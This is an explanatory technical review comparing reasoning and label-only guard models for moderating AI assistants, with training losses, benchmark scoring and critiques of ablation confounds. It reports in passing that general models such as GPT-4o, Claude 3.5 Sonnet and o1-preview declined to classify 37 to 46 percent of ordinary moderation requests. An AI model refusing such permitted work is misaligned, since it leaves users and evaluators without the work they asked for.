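# Separating the effect of reasoning from model size and compute in guard model comparisons

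## How guard models classify content, with and without written reasoning

A guard model is a classifier, separate from the AI assistant it protects, that labels users' messages and the assistant's replies as harmful or not. An operator can use it to block a harmful request before the assistant answers, or to hold back a harmful reply. Most guard models are language models. A developer fine-tunes a pretrained model (the base model), often one with between one and eight billion parameters, on labeled conversations.

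Most early guard models output only a label. Since 2025, many guards have written a passage of reasoning, called the rationale, before the verdict, and their developers report higher accuracy than label-only guards. The two kinds of guard usually differ in other ways too, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement comes from the reasoning.

### The three tasks

Researchers usually test a guard on three yes-or-no questions about an exchange: whether the user's prompt is harmful, whether the assistant's response is harmful, and whether the assistant refused.

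Prompts and responses need separate labels because either can be harmful when the other is not. Measuring over-refusal also requires a separate refusal label, because a harmless response can be either an answer or a refusal. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process, meaning how to stop a running program. The response is harmless whether the assistant explains the command or mistakes the question for a violent one and declines to help.

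People do not agree perfectly on these labels. For their test set, WildGuardTest, Rao and colleagues had three annotators judge each of 1,725 prompt-response pairs and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 at full agreement. Kappa was 0.72 for refusal, 0.55 for prompt harm and 0.50 for response harm. They used the majority vote as the correct answer. A difference of about a point between two guards on the harm tasks therefore depends on labels that the annotators often disagreed about.

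### One exchange through two guards

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) presents a guard model from Meta that outputs labels without written reasoning, and illustrates it with a short exchange. A user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the assistant tells them to go to the zoo and steal one. The guard receives a list of content categories with descriptions, the conversation, an instruction to assess either the user's or the assistant's messages, and the required output format. It outputs only "safe" when asked about the user's message, and "unsafe" followed on a new line by O3, the code for criminal planning, when asked about the assistant's.

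"Safe" and "unsafe" are each one token, the unit of text a language model generates at each step. The probability the model assigns to "unsafe" also serves as a score, so an operator who wants fewer false alarms can require a higher probability before blocking content. Later label-only guards output more fields. According to the model card in FriendliAI's *Qwen3Guard Gen 8B*, that guard labels content as safe, unsafe or controversial, names a category, and marks whether a response is a refusal. A label-only guard doesn't have to generate text. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) attaches three small classification layers to a 395-million-parameter text encoder. The resulting model reads the whole exchange once and returns one label for each of three tasks.

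A reasoning guard gets much the same input. *Safety Through Reasoning* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien, 2025), a paper from NVIDIA, uses a template that contains the content categories, the exchange, and an instruction to think before filling in three lines: prompt harm, response harm and response refusal. For the tiger exchange, an invented rationale might read: "Asking how to buy an exotic animal is not in itself a request for help with a crime. The reply encourages theft by telling the user to steal the animal. The reply goes along with the question instead of declining it." The three lines would then read unharmful, harmful and compliance.

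This is the same verdict the label-only guard gave on the two harm questions. The operator also gets an explanation to read, but pays for more output tokens. The 8-billion-parameter version of GuardReasoner, the reasoning guard described below, writes about 260 tokens per query, compared with 17 for a label-only guard that GuardReasoner's developers trained for comparison.

A reasoning guard's rationale can affect its verdict because a language model conditions every token on all the tokens before it, including those of the rationale. Na points out that the rationale cannot contain new information about the exchange, since the guard produced it from that exchange. It could still make the right answer easier to compute, much as written working helps with long division. Whether moderation decisions are hard enough to need this help is an empirical question.

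### Building a reasoning guard

Prompting a general-purpose model to reason before it classifies requires no extra training. Dedicated reasoning guards more often learn from rationales written by a larger teacher model. The standard example is *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), first released in January 2025. Much of the later work uses it as a baseline or a source of data.

Liu and colleagues started from four public collections of conversations, WildGuardTrain, BeaverTails, Aegis and ToxicChat, which had labels but no reasoning. They gave each example and its correct labels to OpenAI's GPT-4o and asked for the steps that lead to those labels, each step as small as possible and consistent with the conclusion. This produced about 127,000 examples, 86,759 of them from WildGuardTrain, with 460,000 reasoning steps in total, or between three and four per example.

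GPT-4o saw the answer before writing these rationales, so it was justifying a known conclusion, and the rationales do not show how it would have judged the exchange unaided. Sreedhar and colleagues built their training data in the same way with another teacher, DeepSeek-R1, and told it not to mention the labels. When they read 100 of the resulting rationales, they still found frequent references to the labels, along with repetition and overlong deliberation. They had to filter and regenerate the rationales in several rounds.

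The next stage is ordinary fine-tuning. Write $X$ for the prompt, $S$ for the response, $I$ for the instruction, $R$ for the rationale and $Y$ for the correct labels. Liu and colleagues trained base models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters from Meta's Llama family to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reasoning}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log P_\theta(R, Y \mid I, X, S),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and the average runs over the training examples. A label-only guard trained on the same conversations minimises

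$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log P_\theta(Y \mid I, X, S).$$

The only change is that $R$ has gone from the target. It is a bigger change than it looks, because the log-probability in the reasoning loss splits into two parts:

$$\log P_\theta(R, Y \mid I, X, S) = \log P_\theta(R \mid I, X, S) + \log P_\theta(Y \mid I, X, S, R).$$

The rationale term trains the model to reproduce GPT-4o's rationales. The verdict term trains it to state the label after a text that already argues for that label, which is probably easy to learn. If the training targets are about as long as the guard's later outputs, more than 90% of the tokens in the loss are rationale tokens. A label-only guard learns to predict the verdict directly from the exchange, and all of its training signal goes to that task. The two losses therefore produce different weights as well as different outputs, so comparing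 the finished guards mixes the effect of *learning from* rationales with the effect of *writing* them.

GuardReasoner then goes through a further stage that concentrates on hard examples. The fine-tuned model answers each training input several times, with some randomness in the sampling. If all the answers are right, or all are wrong, the researchers drop the input. If the answers are mixed, they keep one correct output and one incorrect output as a pair. They also collect mixed cases from three more models, which they fine-tuned on different subsets of the data, and end up with between 14,000 and 23,000 pairs depending on model size. On these they apply direct preference optimization, a method that makes the preferred output of a pair more likely relative to the rejected one:

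$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hard}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\alpha \log \sigma(A - B).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. $A$ is a constant times the log of the ratio between the correct output's probability under the model being trained and its probability under a frozen reference copy. $B$ is the same quantity for the incorrect output. The weight $\alpha$ ranges from 0.8 to 1.2 and is larger for inputs that the model got wrong more often. An output counts as correct if its verdict matches the label, even if its rationale is unsound.

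Other developers have used reinforcement learning, which strengthens the answers that earn a reward. *GuardReasoner-VL* (Liu et al.) fine-tunes a guard for images and text on rationales, then rewards it for accuracy, correct format and using few tokens. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an internal guard that was first trained with rewards for matching the judgments of human experts. The two gpt-oss-safeguard models follow the same approach and reason about how to apply a policy that the developer writes and includes in the input. A traditional classifier is instead trained on examples labelled under a policy, without being given the policy itself. OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate than its reasoning guards.

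Some guards from 2026 fall between the two types because they reason without writing the reasoning out. CoLaGuard, the system in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026), learns from written rationales early in training and later compresses them into latent steps, which are internal vectors rather than text. The guard in *RealGuard* (2026) also replaces the written rationale with latent steps. LR-Guard, from *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), can turn its latent steps back into readable reasoning on request. These designs depend on a guard being able to keep the benefit of rationales without writing them out each time.

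### How researchers score a guard

Suppose a guard screens 1,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful, with these results:

| | Guard flags it | Guard lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (100) | 80 | 20 |
| Harmless (900) | 40 | 860 |

Precision is the share of flagged messages that really are harmful, here 80 of 120, or 66.7%. Recall is the share of harmful messages that the guard flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two,

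$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}},$$

which gives 72.7 on a scale from 0 to 100. For the refusal task the same formula applies, with refusals in place of harmful messages. Plain accuracy would be 94% in this example, mostly because harmless messages are common and easy.

F1 depends on the mix of harmful and harmless messages. With 9,000 harmless messages instead of 900, and the same error rates, the guard would raise 400 false alarms and its F1 would fall to 27.6. Benchmarks tend to contain a much larger share of harmful content than ordinary traffic does, so a guard can have a good F1 on a benchmark and still raise more false alarms than any operator would accept in use. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, notes that real deployments often require that fewer than 1% of harmless items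 be flagged. The guard in the table flags 40 of 900, or 4.4%.

To measure recall at 1% false positives, the evaluator raises the score threshold for flagging until the guard flags at most 1% of harmless messages (nine in this example), then counts the harmful messages the guard still catches. If it catches 45 of the 100 harmful messages, recall is 45%. The result depends only on how the guard ranks the messages, so rescaling all the scores without changing their order doesn't affect it.

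This measure needs a score, which a reasoning guard produces later than a label-only guard. Chegini and colleagues read the label-only score right after the input, from the probabilities of the words "Safe" and "Unsafe". For the reasoning version, they let the model finish its rationale, append the opening of the verdict field, and read the same two probabilities there. The reasoning score therefore measures the guard's confidence after it has written a rationale for one of the labels.

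Most of the comparisons use some part of the 13-test suite that Liu and colleagues assembled. Six tests cover prompts (ToxicChat, OpenAI Moderation, AegisSafetyTest, SimpleSafetyTests, HarmBench and WildGuardTest), five cover responses (HarmBench, SafeRLHF, BeaverTails, XSTest and WildGuardTest), and two cover refusals (XSTest and WildGuardTest).

The method used to average the 13 benchmark scores can change the result by several points. Liu and colleagues weight each benchmark by its size within a task, then take the unweighted mean of the three tasks. ToxicChat, with 2,853 of the 6,987 prompts, therefore makes up about 41% of the prompt score, while SimpleSafetyTests, with 100 prompts, makes up just over 1%. On the prompt task, the 8B GuardReasoner scores 81.1 and Meta's label-only Llama Guard 3 scores 68.5. If each benchmark counts equally, the same verdicts give scores of 86.9 and 79.8,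 which reduces GuardReasoner's lead from 12.6 points to 7.1. Na also weights benchmarks by size, but Sreedhar and colleagues take an unweighted mean over nine tests and leave out refusal, so their averages are not on the same scale as Na's.

Liu and colleagues report that GuardReasoner 8B scores almost 21 F1 points higher than Llama Guard 3 across all three tasks. Both guards started from the same Llama 3.1 8B base, and only GuardReasoner writes a rationale. But GuardReasoner was also trained on different data, had an additional training stage, and uses more computation per verdict, so this comparison alone doesn't show whether the rationale caused the higher score.

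## What else differs when a reasoning guard scores higher

At least six differences between two guards can produce a gap in their scores:

1. The guards start from different base models.
2. Their training data differ in amount, in source, or in the content rules behind the labels.
3. Their developers train them differently, for example with an extra round on hard examples.
4. One guard learns from rationales, which changes its weights whether or not it later writes any.
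5. One guard writes a rationale at inference, so its verdict can draw on more text and more computation.
6. The evaluators prompt the guards differently, or use different rules to turn their outputs into yes-or-no answers.

Only learning from rationales and writing them are effects of reasoning. Published comparisons tend to change most of the list at once.

### GuardReasoner's lead over two label-only guards

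Liu and colleagues report that GuardReasoner 8B averages 84.09 F1 over the three tasks. That is 20.84 points higher than Llama Guard 3 8B (63.25), but only 2.13 points higher than WildGuard 7B (81.96), which Rao and colleagues trained. Neither Llama Guard 3 nor WildGuard writes a rationale, yet their averages differ by almost 19 points.

Each average is a weighted sum of test scores, so the leads split into contributions from individual tests:

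| Tests | Points of the lead over Llama Guard 3 8B | Points of the lead over WildGuard 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal detection (two tests) | 11.2 | 0.0 |
| ToxicChat prompts | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| BeaverTails and SafeRLHF responses | 4.7 | 0.9 |
| The other eight tests | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| Total | 20.8 | 2.1 |

More than half of GuardReasoner's lead over Llama Guard 3 comes from refusal detection, a task Llama Guard 3 doesn't perform because it only labels content safe or unsafe. For earlier Llama Guard models, Rao and colleagues counted "safe" as a refusal and "unsafe" as compliance, so every harmless, helpful answer counted as a refusal. Llama Guard 3 scores 54.3 on the WildGuardTest refusal test, close to the 53.8 that Llama Guard 2 gets under that rule, so Liu and colleagues probably used the same rule. *RealGuard* leaves Llama Guard 3's refusal score blank instead. On the two harm tasks alone, GuardReasoner's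 lead averages 14.4 points.

Most of those points come from ToxicChat, BeaverTails and SafeRLHF. Liu and colleagues trained GuardReasoner on other examples from ToxicChat and BeaverTails, and SafeRLHF has the same publisher as BeaverTails. Meta aligned Llama Guard 3 with different categories, those in the hazard taxonomy of the industry group MLCommons. The model card in Microsoft Azure's *Llama Guard 3 8B* says that comparing guards is not straightforward, because each should do better on test data whose policy resembles its own. Llama Guard 3 scores higher than GuardReasoner on two prompt tests for which GuardReasoner had no matching training data, by 79.7 to 72.0 on OpenAI Moderation and 98.9 to 91.9 on HarmBench.

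The two guards share a base model, which rules out one cause but leaves the other five open. An experiment by Rao and colleagues suggests how much training data alone could affect scores. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, the base model of Llama Guard 2, on WildGuardTrain. Neither guard was trained with rationales. Under Liu and colleagues' weighting, Rao and colleagues' guard averages 81.7 and Llama Guard 2 averages 62.2, a gap of 19.5 points, though this gap also includes the effect of the awkward refusal rule.

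Llama Guard 2's score is 62.2 here, not the 64.2 that Liu and colleagues report, because their XSTest refusal scores for several baselines mistakenly repeat the response-harm scores that Rao and colleagues had published. WildGuard's XSTest refusal score should be 92.8, not 94.7, which raises GuardReasoner's lead over WildGuard from 2.13 to about 2.3 points.

WildGuard is the closer competitor and in some ways the better control. It has the same three outputs as GuardReasoner, and all of its 86,759 training examples are also in GuardReasoner's training set. But it uses a different base model, Mistral 7B, and was trained without GuardReasoner's other 40,785 examples, its rationales, or its preference training on hard cases.

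The base model probably matters little here. Rao and colleagues trained six base models of seven to eight billion parameters on the same data. Average F1 ranged only from 85.9 to 87.0 on public prompt tests and from 78.8 to 82.4 on public response tests. Llama 3 8B scored 0.1 below Mistral on prompts and 0.6 below it on responses.

The extra training data are a stronger candidate for explaining GuardReasoner's lead over WildGuard. Nearly all of that lead comes from the three tests related to collections that only GuardReasoner trained on. One of these is ToxicChat, which consists of real users' messages to a chatbot and on which GuardReasoner leads by 8.0 points. When Rao and colleagues removed the 1,888 real user messages from WildGuard's training data, its ToxicChat score fell by 10.3 points, from 70.8 to 60.5. A small amount of relevant data can therefore change a guard's score on this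 test by more than GuardReasoner's lead. Against this explanation, the label-only guards that Liu and colleagues trained on the full mixture did not, on average, beat those they trained on WildGuardTrain alone.

Label-only guards don't need billions of parameters to score as well as GuardReasoner's smallest version, which has one billion parameters and averages 81.75. The 395-million-parameter label-only encoder that Na trained on GuardReasoner's examples averages 82.90. The smallest GuardReasoner also scores almost as high as WildGuard, which is seven times its size, but this is not good evidence that reasoning made the difference, since a smaller guard scores higher without it.

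### How the evaluation itself moves scores

Liu and colleagues also tested general-purpose models, some of them both with and without an instruction to think step by step. The instruction raised GPT-4o's average from 73.72 to 78.62, but GPT-4's only from 79.57 to 79.85. These comparisons keep the model fixed, unlike those between guards. However, GPT-4o declined to process 37% of the requests, and Liu and colleagues counted each of these cases as a "harmful" or "refusal" label. If the step-by-step instruction made GPT-4o decline less often, its score could rise without any improvement in judgment.

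The same rule affects other rows. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which averages 60.87, declined 46% of requests. Two models built to reason at length, o1-preview and QwQ-preview, average 74.63 and 56.55, both well below WildGuard. These scores are weak evidence against reasoning, because Liu and colleagues tested the two models on a 5% sample of each benchmark (at least 100 items), and o1-preview declined 40% of requests.

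Prompt wording also affects scores. GPT-4 scores 79.7 on WildGuardTest prompts in Liu and colleagues' evaluation and 87.9 in Rao and colleagues'. Rao and colleagues tried several prompts, including one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and kept the one that worked best overall, which asks for one-word answers.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of the prompt directly in *ReasoningShield*. Their guard screens the reasoning that AI assistants write before answering, and it writes its own analysis before each verdict. On reasoning from open-weight assistants, the 3-billion-parameter version scores 91.8. GPT-4o scores 76.0 with Llama Guard 3's prompt, which gives the guard its headline lead of 15.8 points. With the prompt that Li and colleagues wrote for their own guard, GPT-4o scores 87.8, and the lead shrinks to 4.0. On reasoning from commercial assistants, the same change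 of prompt cuts the lead from 15.8 to 1.2. But the new prompt lowered the score of Google's Gemma 3 on the open-weight set from 81.6 to 73.7.

Some label-only guards have a prompt that leaves out information the test requires. Sreedhar and colleagues tested guards on custom policies, which are content rules supplied at inference that may differ from those used in training. WildGuard's prompt has no place for a policy, and it scored 68.8. They also trained a label-only guard from Llama 3.1 8B on WildGuard's data, with the policy in its prompt, and it scored 84.5. Both guards scored 83.2 on ordinary safety tests. Sreedhar and colleagues treat WildGuard's poor result as a weakness of non-reasoning guards, but their own label-only guard doesn't have that weakness. Comparing a reasoning guard only with WildGuard on the custom-policy tests would therefore wrongly attribute almost 16 points to rationales.

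Guards with more than two labels need a rule for converting them to harmful or harmless. NVIDIA's Aegis Guard has a "needs caution" label, which its defensive version treats as harmful and its permissive version treats as harmless. In Liu and colleagues' results, these versions average 60.00 and 62.41, a larger gap than the one between GuardReasoner and WildGuard. *RealGuard* notes that Qwen3Guard's higher scores on user requests also depend on a "loose" mapping of its labels.

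The scoring program has a smaller effect. Na rescored the published GuardReasoner 1B and got 82.05, while Liu and colleagues report 81.75. A 0.3-point difference is negligible beside a 20-point gap, but it matters when the effect under study is below one point. The choice of metric can reverse a ranking. Chegini and colleagues found that rationales raised a guard's accuracy but lowered its recall at a 1% false positive rate.

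### gpt-oss-safeguard and its reasoning baselines

The comparison OpenAI published with its gpt-oss-safeguard models in October 2025 has a different limitation, because every model in it reasons. The guards are fine-tuned from OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, which activate only some of their parameters for each token. The larger guard has 117 billion parameters, of which about 5.1 billion are active, and the smaller has 21 billion, of which 3.6 billion are active.

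OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports results on one internal test and two public ones. In the internal test, each model receives several policies at once, and an answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference labels for all of them.

| Model | Internal test, accuracy (%) | OpenAI Moderation, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
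|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| Internal Safety Reasoner | 52.2 | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5 | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1 | 78.7 | 75.9 |

The comparison between each guard and its gpt-oss counterpart is unusually well controlled because both models have the same starting weights and write out reasoning before they answer. They differ in OpenAI's further training, which added 13.8 points for the larger model and 11.5 for the smaller on the internal test. On the public tests, it added between 2.5 and 4.2 points. The internal test uses OpenAI's own policies and labels, so the larger gain there could come partly from training data that resemble the test.

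The comparison with gpt-5-thinking is much less controlled because the models differ in base model, training data and training method as well as size. OpenAI calls it surprising that its guards beat gpt-5-thinking on the internal test given their small size, but gpt-5-thinking beats both guards on ToxicChat. Size within the guard family has little effect on these tests. The larger guard has more than five times as many total parameters as the smaller one, but it scores only 2.7 points higher on the internal test, the same on OpenAI Moderation and 0.6 points lower on ToxicChat.

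None of these rows measures the value of reasoning, because none comes from a label-only guard. OpenAI could have measured it by training gpt-oss on the same examples to output labels alone, or by having gpt-oss-safeguard answer without its reasoning. Developers can set the guards' reasoning effort to low, medium or high, but the classification results don't list these settings separately.

### Separating the effects of learning from rationales and writing them

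Comparing two perfectly matched guards still mixes the effect of learning from rationales with the effect of writing them. Separating these effects takes four F1 scores, $F_{ab}$, where $a = 1$ if the guard's training data contained rationales, $b = 1$ if it writes a rationale at inference, and each is 0 otherwise.

| | Gives the verdict directly | Writes a rationale first |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on labels only | $F_{00}$ | $F_{01}$ |
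| Trained on rationales | $F_{10}$ | $F_{11}$ |

An ordinary label-only guard gives $F_{00}$, and an ordinary reasoning guard gives $F_{11}$. The difference between them splits into two parts:

$$F_{11} - F_{00} = (F_{10} - F_{00}) + (F_{11} - F_{10}).$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $F_{00}$ is 80, $F_{10}$ is 83 and $F_{11}$ is 84. Rationales then improve the guard by four points, but three of those points come from training. An operator could keep those three points without having the guard write a rationale for every message.

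A same-base comparison, which trains one base model on the same examples with and without rationales, measures the total, $F_{11} - F_{00}$. The labels, number of passes over the data, prompt and scoring must also match. Any extra training stage must go to both guards or to neither. If only the reasoning guard gets preference training on hard examples, as in GuardReasoner's full recipe, the difference includes the benefit of that stage.

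The difference $F_{10} - F_{00}$ measures what the guard learns from rationales. It has the same requirements, but inference compute is already matched because both guards answer directly. CoLaGuard, the latent-reasoning guard in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, resembles the $F_{10}$ guard, but its latent steps still add computation before the verdict.

The contrast $F_{11} - F_{10}$ measures what writing a rationale adds once the guard has been trained on rationales. The researcher runs the same weights with and without the rationale, so the base model, data and training stay fixed. A fair score without the rationale is hard to get. Chegini and colleagues score the verdict straight after the input, and for models that reason by default they first insert an empty thinking section. A guard that always wrote a rationale during training has never had to give a verdict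 in that position. If it does badly there, the unfamiliar format may be the cause, in which case the contrast overstates the value of writing the rationale.

Dual-mode training reduces this problem because it trains the guard on both formats. Sreedhar and colleagues randomly assigned half of the training examples to a reasoning mode and half to a direct mode, with a marker for the mode at the start of each prompt. However, the resulting guard was trained on rationales for only half of its examples, so its direct mode isn't quite the same as $F_{10}$ for a guard trained entirely on rationales.

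The score $F_{01}$ is the hardest to obtain, because a model fine-tuned to output bare labels may no longer write useful reasoning when asked. Researchers more often prompt a general-purpose model with no guard training, both with and without reasoning, as Liu and colleagues did with GPT-4o. This measures the effect of reasoning on a prompted model, which may differ from its effect on a trained guard. If all four scores are available, $F_{11} - F_{10} - F_{01} + F_{00}$ is positive when training on rationales makes writing them more useful.

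Random variation also limits what these comparisons can detect. Sreedhar and colleagues average four sets of sampled outputs from each trained guard, which accounts for random variation in sampling but not in training. Na trains each setting three times with different random seeds, so those results include variation between training runs. A single training run per setting is weak evidence for an effect of a point or less.

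Inference compute is the only thing this design can't hold fixed when a guard writes rationales. The extra tokens add both computation and text, so $F_{11} - F_{10}$ combines the effects of the two. Replacing the rationale with filler of the same length is one way to test whether its content matters. Another is to give the label-only guard the same amount of computation, for instance through a larger base model.

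## The same base model trained with and without rationales

Three groups have trained the same base model with and without rationales and averaged the results over standard moderation tests. Their estimates of the gain from rationales range from zero to almost 16 F1 points.

| Study | Base model | Labels only | With rationales | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B | 72.28 | 81.01 | +8.73 |
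| Liu and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | 72.74 | 81.94 | +9.20 |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 67.48 | 83.34 | +15.86 |
| Na | Llama 3.2 1B | 81.42 | 81.35 | −0.07 |
| Sreedhar and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B | 80.7 | 83.0 | +2.3 |
| Sreedhar and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 83.2 | 84.1 | +0.9 |

The guards trained on rationales score between 81 and 84, while the label-only guards score between 67 and 83. The papers therefore disagree mostly about how well a label-only guard can perform. The choice of tests explains little of this disagreement. Sreedhar and colleagues use different tests and leave out refusal, but Na uses the same 13 tests as Liu and colleagues and nearly the same training data, and the two papers' 1B label-only guards still differ by nine points.

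### A large gain over a weak baseline

At each size, Liu and colleagues trained three guards: one on WildGuardTrain with labels only, one on the mixture of four collections used for GuardReasoner with labels only, and one on the same mixture with GPT-4o's rationales. The scores below leave out the later preference training on hard examples, which added another 0.7 to 1.0 points.

| Size and task | Labels only, WildGuardTrain | Labels only, mixture | Rationales, mixture | Gain from rationales on the mixture |
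|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, prompt harm | 62.96 | 70.74 | 78.57 | 7.83 |
| 1B, response harm | 72.05 | 77.99 | 78.46 | 0.47 |
| 1B, refusal | 87.96 | 68.10 | 85.99 | 17.89 |
| 1B, average | 74.32 | 72.28 | 81.01 | 8.73 |
| 3B, prompt harm | 58.43 | 78.05 | 80.00 | 1.95 |
| 3B, response harm | 74.23 | 66.78 | 79.30 | 12.52 |
| 3B, refusal | 88.16 | 73.38 | 86.51 | 13.13 |
| 3B, average | 73.61 | 72.74 | 81.94 | 9.20 |
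| 8B, prompt harm | 74.29 | 66.13 | 80.35 | 14.22 |
| 8B, response harm | 74.74 | 79.75 | 80.03 | 0.28 |
| 8B, refusal | 87.65 | 56.57 | 89.64 | 33.07 |
| 8B, average | 78.89 | 67.48 | 83.34 | 15.86 |

One average in the table differs from the published one. Liu and colleagues report 74.71 for the 1B guard trained on the mixture's labels, but its three task scores average 72.28. Every other average in their ablation matches its task scores, so either this average or one of its task scores is probably a misprint. They calculate the 1B gain as 6.30 points from the printed average, but it is 8.73 points if calculated from the task scores.

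The two versions of the mixture are closely matched in size and training compute. The version with rationales has 127,544 examples and the one without has 129,825, because 2,281 of the ToxicChat examples never received a rationale. Training the 1B model took 6.3 GPU-hours with rationales and 6.7 without, and training the 8B model took 25.2 with and 21.3 without.

The pattern of gains is hard to explain as an effect of reasoning. On response harm, rationales add less than half a point at 1B and 8B but 12.5 points at 3B. On prompt harm, the gain is smallest at 3B. The guards trained on rationales improve steadily with size on both tasks, while the label-only guards' scores on response harm fall from 78.0 at 1B to 66.8 at 3B, then rise to 79.8 at 8B. Something other than a lack of reasoning must have gone wrong in at least some of the label-only runs.

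Refusal detection shows the problem most clearly. An 8B label-only guard trained on WildGuardTrain scores 87.65, and the same base model trained on the larger mixture scores 56.57. Adding data lowered the score by 31 points on a task that Liu and colleagues call relatively simple. Missing labels are one possible cause. WildGuardTrain marks whether each response is a refusal, but the other three collections were built to record harm. If the label-only training targets left the refusal field empty for those examples, or filled it with a default, about a third of the training data would have taught the guard to label refusals incorrectly. Liu and colleagues don't explain how they handled these examples.

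Whatever the cause, refusal alone accounts for 11.0 of the 15.9 points that rationales appear to add at 8B. The size of the gain also depends heavily on which label-only guard is the baseline. The next table compares the 8B rationale guard's score of 83.34 with different label-only baselines.

| Label-only baseline at 8B | Average | Rationale guard's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the mixture | 67.48 | 15.86 |
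| Trained on WildGuardTrain | 78.89 | 4.45 |
| Better of those two guards on each task | 80.56 | 2.78 |
| Rao and colleagues' guard, trained on WildGuardTrain | 81.7 | 1.6 |

Only the first row holds the training data fixed. The third row describes a guard that nobody trained, and choosing the better score for each task after seeing the results favors the label-only side. It still shows that label-only training reached 80.56 within the same set of experiments, though not with a single guard. The same calculation reduces the gain to 2.1 points at 1B and 1.8 at 3B. Rao and colleagues' guard starts from Llama 3 instead of Llama 3.1 and, like the guard in the second row, was trained on about 41,000 fewer examples than the rationale guard. It still scores almost three points higher than the guard that Liu and colleagues trained on the same WildGuardTrain labels. This suggests that Liu and colleagues'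 label-only training was weak even without the mixture.

A weak baseline also makes the large gain in *RSafe* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2025) harder to interpret. RSafe starts from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and is trained without a teacher model, using reinforcement learning on about 10,000 labeled examples, with rewards for correct verdicts and the required format. Across six tests, the full system's F1 averages 81.8, and a version marked "w/o reason" averages 71.5. More than half of the 10.4-point gap comes from XSTest responses, where the full system scores 81.6 and the version without reasoning scores 47.4. On OpenAI Moderation, the version without reasoning scores 1.6 points higher.

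It is unclear exactly what this ablation removes, because Zheng and colleagues attribute the drop to their "guided reasoning" module, which includes both the list of safety categories in the prompt and the instruction to reason before answering. The ablated version scores only slightly higher than RSafe without reinforcement learning, which averages 69.6.

If the ablated guard did go through reinforcement learning and output only labels, there is a simple reason why it might have learned little. The method, group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), judges each sampled output against the average for the same input:

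$$A_i = \rho_i - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\rho_j.$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the reward for output $i$ and $M$ is the number of samples, which is four. If a guard gives the same verdict all four times, all the rewards are equal and every $A_i$ is zero. That input then provides no training signal about accuracy, even if all four verdicts are wrong. Samples that contain a rationale have more chances to diverge. Ordinary supervised training on the labels avoids this problem and would be the natural baseline, but the main results don't include a guard trained that way on the same 10,000 examples.

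### The same comparison with a stronger baseline

In 2026 Na reran the 1B comparison on GuardReasoner's public training data, which has 127,465 examples, almost the same number as the set Liu and colleagues describe. Na trained one copy of Llama 3.2 1B to write the rationale and then the verdict, and another to write only the verdict. Both runs used one pass over the data, batches of 16, the same optimizer and learning-rate schedule, and a loss computed only on the output tokens.

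The guards trained on rationales averaged 81.35, slightly above the 81.01 scored by the comparable 1B guard from Liu and colleagues. The label-only guards averaged 81.42, which is 9.1 points above the original label-only baseline, or 6.7 if the printed average of 74.71 is correct. At this size, a better-trained label-only guard therefore removes the entire original gain from rationales.

The labels may explain part of the improvement. According to Na, every example in the public corpus has a verdict for all three tasks. Na kept those verdicts and deleted the rationales, while Liu and colleagues trained their label-only guards on the original collections. This difference fits the idea that missing refusal labels weakened Liu and colleagues' baseline, but doesn't prove it, because the two experiments also used different training settings.

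Three training runs per version are enough to rule out a large effect but not a small one. Na reports a standard deviation of at most 0.4 points between seeds. The standard error of the difference between two three-run averages is then at most

$$0.4 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3}+\tfrac{1}{3}} \approx 0.33,$$

and with so few runs a 95% interval extends about 0.9 points either way. The result is compatible with rationales adding 0.8 points or costing 1.0. It is not compatible with a gain of six or nine.

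The published GuardReasoner 1B reaches 82.05 under Na's scoring, 0.63 points above the label-only guard. But its developers gave it the extra stage of preference training, which added about a point at 1B in their own ablation and could account for the whole lead.

Na trained the Llama guards with low-rank adapters, which freeze the original weight matrix $W_0$ and learn only a small correction to it, $\Delta W = BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are narrow matrices. Updating all the weights, or making more than one pass over the data, might help a guard learn to write useful rationales more than it would help one learn to output labels. But the close match with GuardReasoner's scores makes it unlikely that the adapters held the rationale guard back by much. The scores for the two sets of 1B guards are also not broken down by task, so a loss on refusal could be offsetting a gain on prompt harm.

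A more serious limit is that the study includes no label-only guard at 3B, although Na concludes that rationales bring no measurable improvement "at both 1.24B and 3B". For 3B, Na compares the published score of GuardReasoner 3B, 82.50, with that of a much smaller label-only encoder that has a different architecture and different pretraining. This shows that a label-only guard can match a 3B reasoning guard, but not what rationales did for the 3B guard. The study also has no same-base runs at 8B, the size at which Liu and colleagues reported their largest gain.

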